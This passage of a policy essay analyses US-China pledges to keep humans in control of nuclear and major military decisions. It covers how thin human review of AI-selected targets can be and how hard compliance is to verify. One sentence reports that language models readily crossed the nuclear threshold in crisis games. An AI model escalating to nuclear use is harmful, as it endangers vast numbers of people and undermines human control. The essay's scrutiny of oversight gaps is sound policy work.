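The line is also unclear in those minutes, because it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the advice behind it. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. If an AI system had checked the data first and reported 99 per cent confidence in an attack, a person would still have made the decision, and both governments could truthfully have said that they had kept the limit. Language models readily crossed the nuclear threshold in Payne's crisis games, so machine advice may deserve as much attention as the launch order. The 2022 commitment by the three Western powers was broader, covering the actions that inform a decision as well as those that carry it out.

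No outsider can see a breach of either version, and even a launch would not reveal whether a person or a machine had ordered it. Nuclear command systems are among a state's most secret systems, and an inspector who learned enough to confirm that a person was in charge might also learn how to cut that person off from the weapons. This is an extreme case of the problem that Coe and Vaynman use to explain why arms control is rare.

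The line will probably hold, but mainly because hardly anyone wants to cross it, so it is weak evidence that the two governments could keep a limit on something they did want. It also places no other limits on their nuclear forces. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball 2026) describes the United States, China and Russia all upgrading their arsenals, including with "more usable" tactical weapons.

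### A human in every major military decision

The Shenzhen line applies to weapons that armies use all the time, so it could restrain much more. Whether it does depends on what "major" and "involved" mean.

"Major" could refer to the number of deaths, the importance of the target, the risk of escalation or the size of the force. Sinking an empty patrol boat near Taiwan might start a war without killing anyone. A thousand drone strikes might each be minor but together amount to an invasion. The two governments could write a list of actions that always count, such as attacks on the other's territory or satellites, but nothing suggests that they have.

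Requiring that a human be "involved" excludes even less, because a person approves each target in the second row of the table, watches the weapon in the third, and at least launches it in the fourth.

War also rewards the side that automates more. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act faster than its adversaries. He warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. According to Fakti.bg, The Washington Post reported that American forces used Anthropic's AI to find and destroy nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds.

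Suppose an officer has to approve 180 machine-chosen targets in an hour, which gives her 20 seconds for each. If one target in ten is a mistake and she catches two of the 18 mistakes, her side makes 16 wrongful strikes. With ten minutes for each target she might catch 15, leaving three, but she would need 30 hours to review the list alone, and finishing it within the hour would take 30 officers.

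The example resembles an alleged real case. In 2024 *+972 Magazine* quoted unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who said they spent about 20 seconds on each person an AI system marked as a militant in Gaza, despite knowing that the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. The Israeli army replied that its analysts examine targets independently.

An officer can be involved by any ordinary meaning of the word, with nothing fired without her consent, and still hardly affect what happens. A government would accept this as human control by its own officers but dismiss it as a formality if its rival did the same.

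Negotiators could set a minimum time for an officer to consider each target, but that would replace a qualitative limit with a quantitative one. Sixty seconds stands out no more than 45 or 90, and an army under attack would want to go lower. A rival could not check the time either, because a building looks the same after a strike whether the officer thought for ten minutes or ten seconds.

Counting how often officers reject a target would not show whether they review targets carefully. An officer may approve every target out of carelessness or because the machine is very accurate. An army could test its officers by slipping false targets into the list during exercises and counting how many they caught. This would be a good test, but a rival would learn the results only if the army shared them.

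A clearer line would be that no weapon may fire at a target that a person has not approved. This would forbid the automatic defence of ships, so negotiators would have to make an exception for incoming missiles, and then perhaps for drones, which often have to be shot down just as quickly. The Red Cross would instead prohibit autonomous weapons that directly target people or behave unpredictably, and restrict the rest. A ban on targeting people would still allow automatic ship defences and is closer to what most critics object to. But a weapon that is allowed to attack trucks will kill their drivers, and an army could describe most of its targets as vehicles or buildings.

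### What would show that the line binds

Trump and Xi probably agreed easily because the line requires so little of them. Bessent said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" between the two countries. A rule that slowed down targeting would greatly affect that competition, since each army wants to act faster than the other.

A promise that is easy to make can still become important. Delegates expected little from the 1899 ban on gas shells, but it gave later governments a precedent for the Geneva Protocol. The Shenzhen understanding could likewise give an American or Chinese officer grounds to object to a system that nobody supervises. It would help if the officer had an agreed text to quote. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, and they could easily publish the same sentence in English and Chinese.

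Publishing the line would make it easier to recognise, but would not show that either side feels bound by it. Better evidence would be a government acting differently because of it. An army might limit its rate of strikes to what its officers can properly check, or discipline a commander who let them approve targets without reviewing them. Either government could accept in Geneva the provision for reviewing AI-selected targets that the Americans and Russians removed in September.

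The revised American directive may be the first real test of the understanding. If the Pentagon requires a person to check each target, and gives that person enough time, it will have accepted a disadvantage. If it weakens the present standard, the understanding will have failed to restrain even the government that announced it. China publishes far less about how its forces operate, so American officials would have trouble telling whether it was complying, and Chinese officers could comply without getting credit for it.
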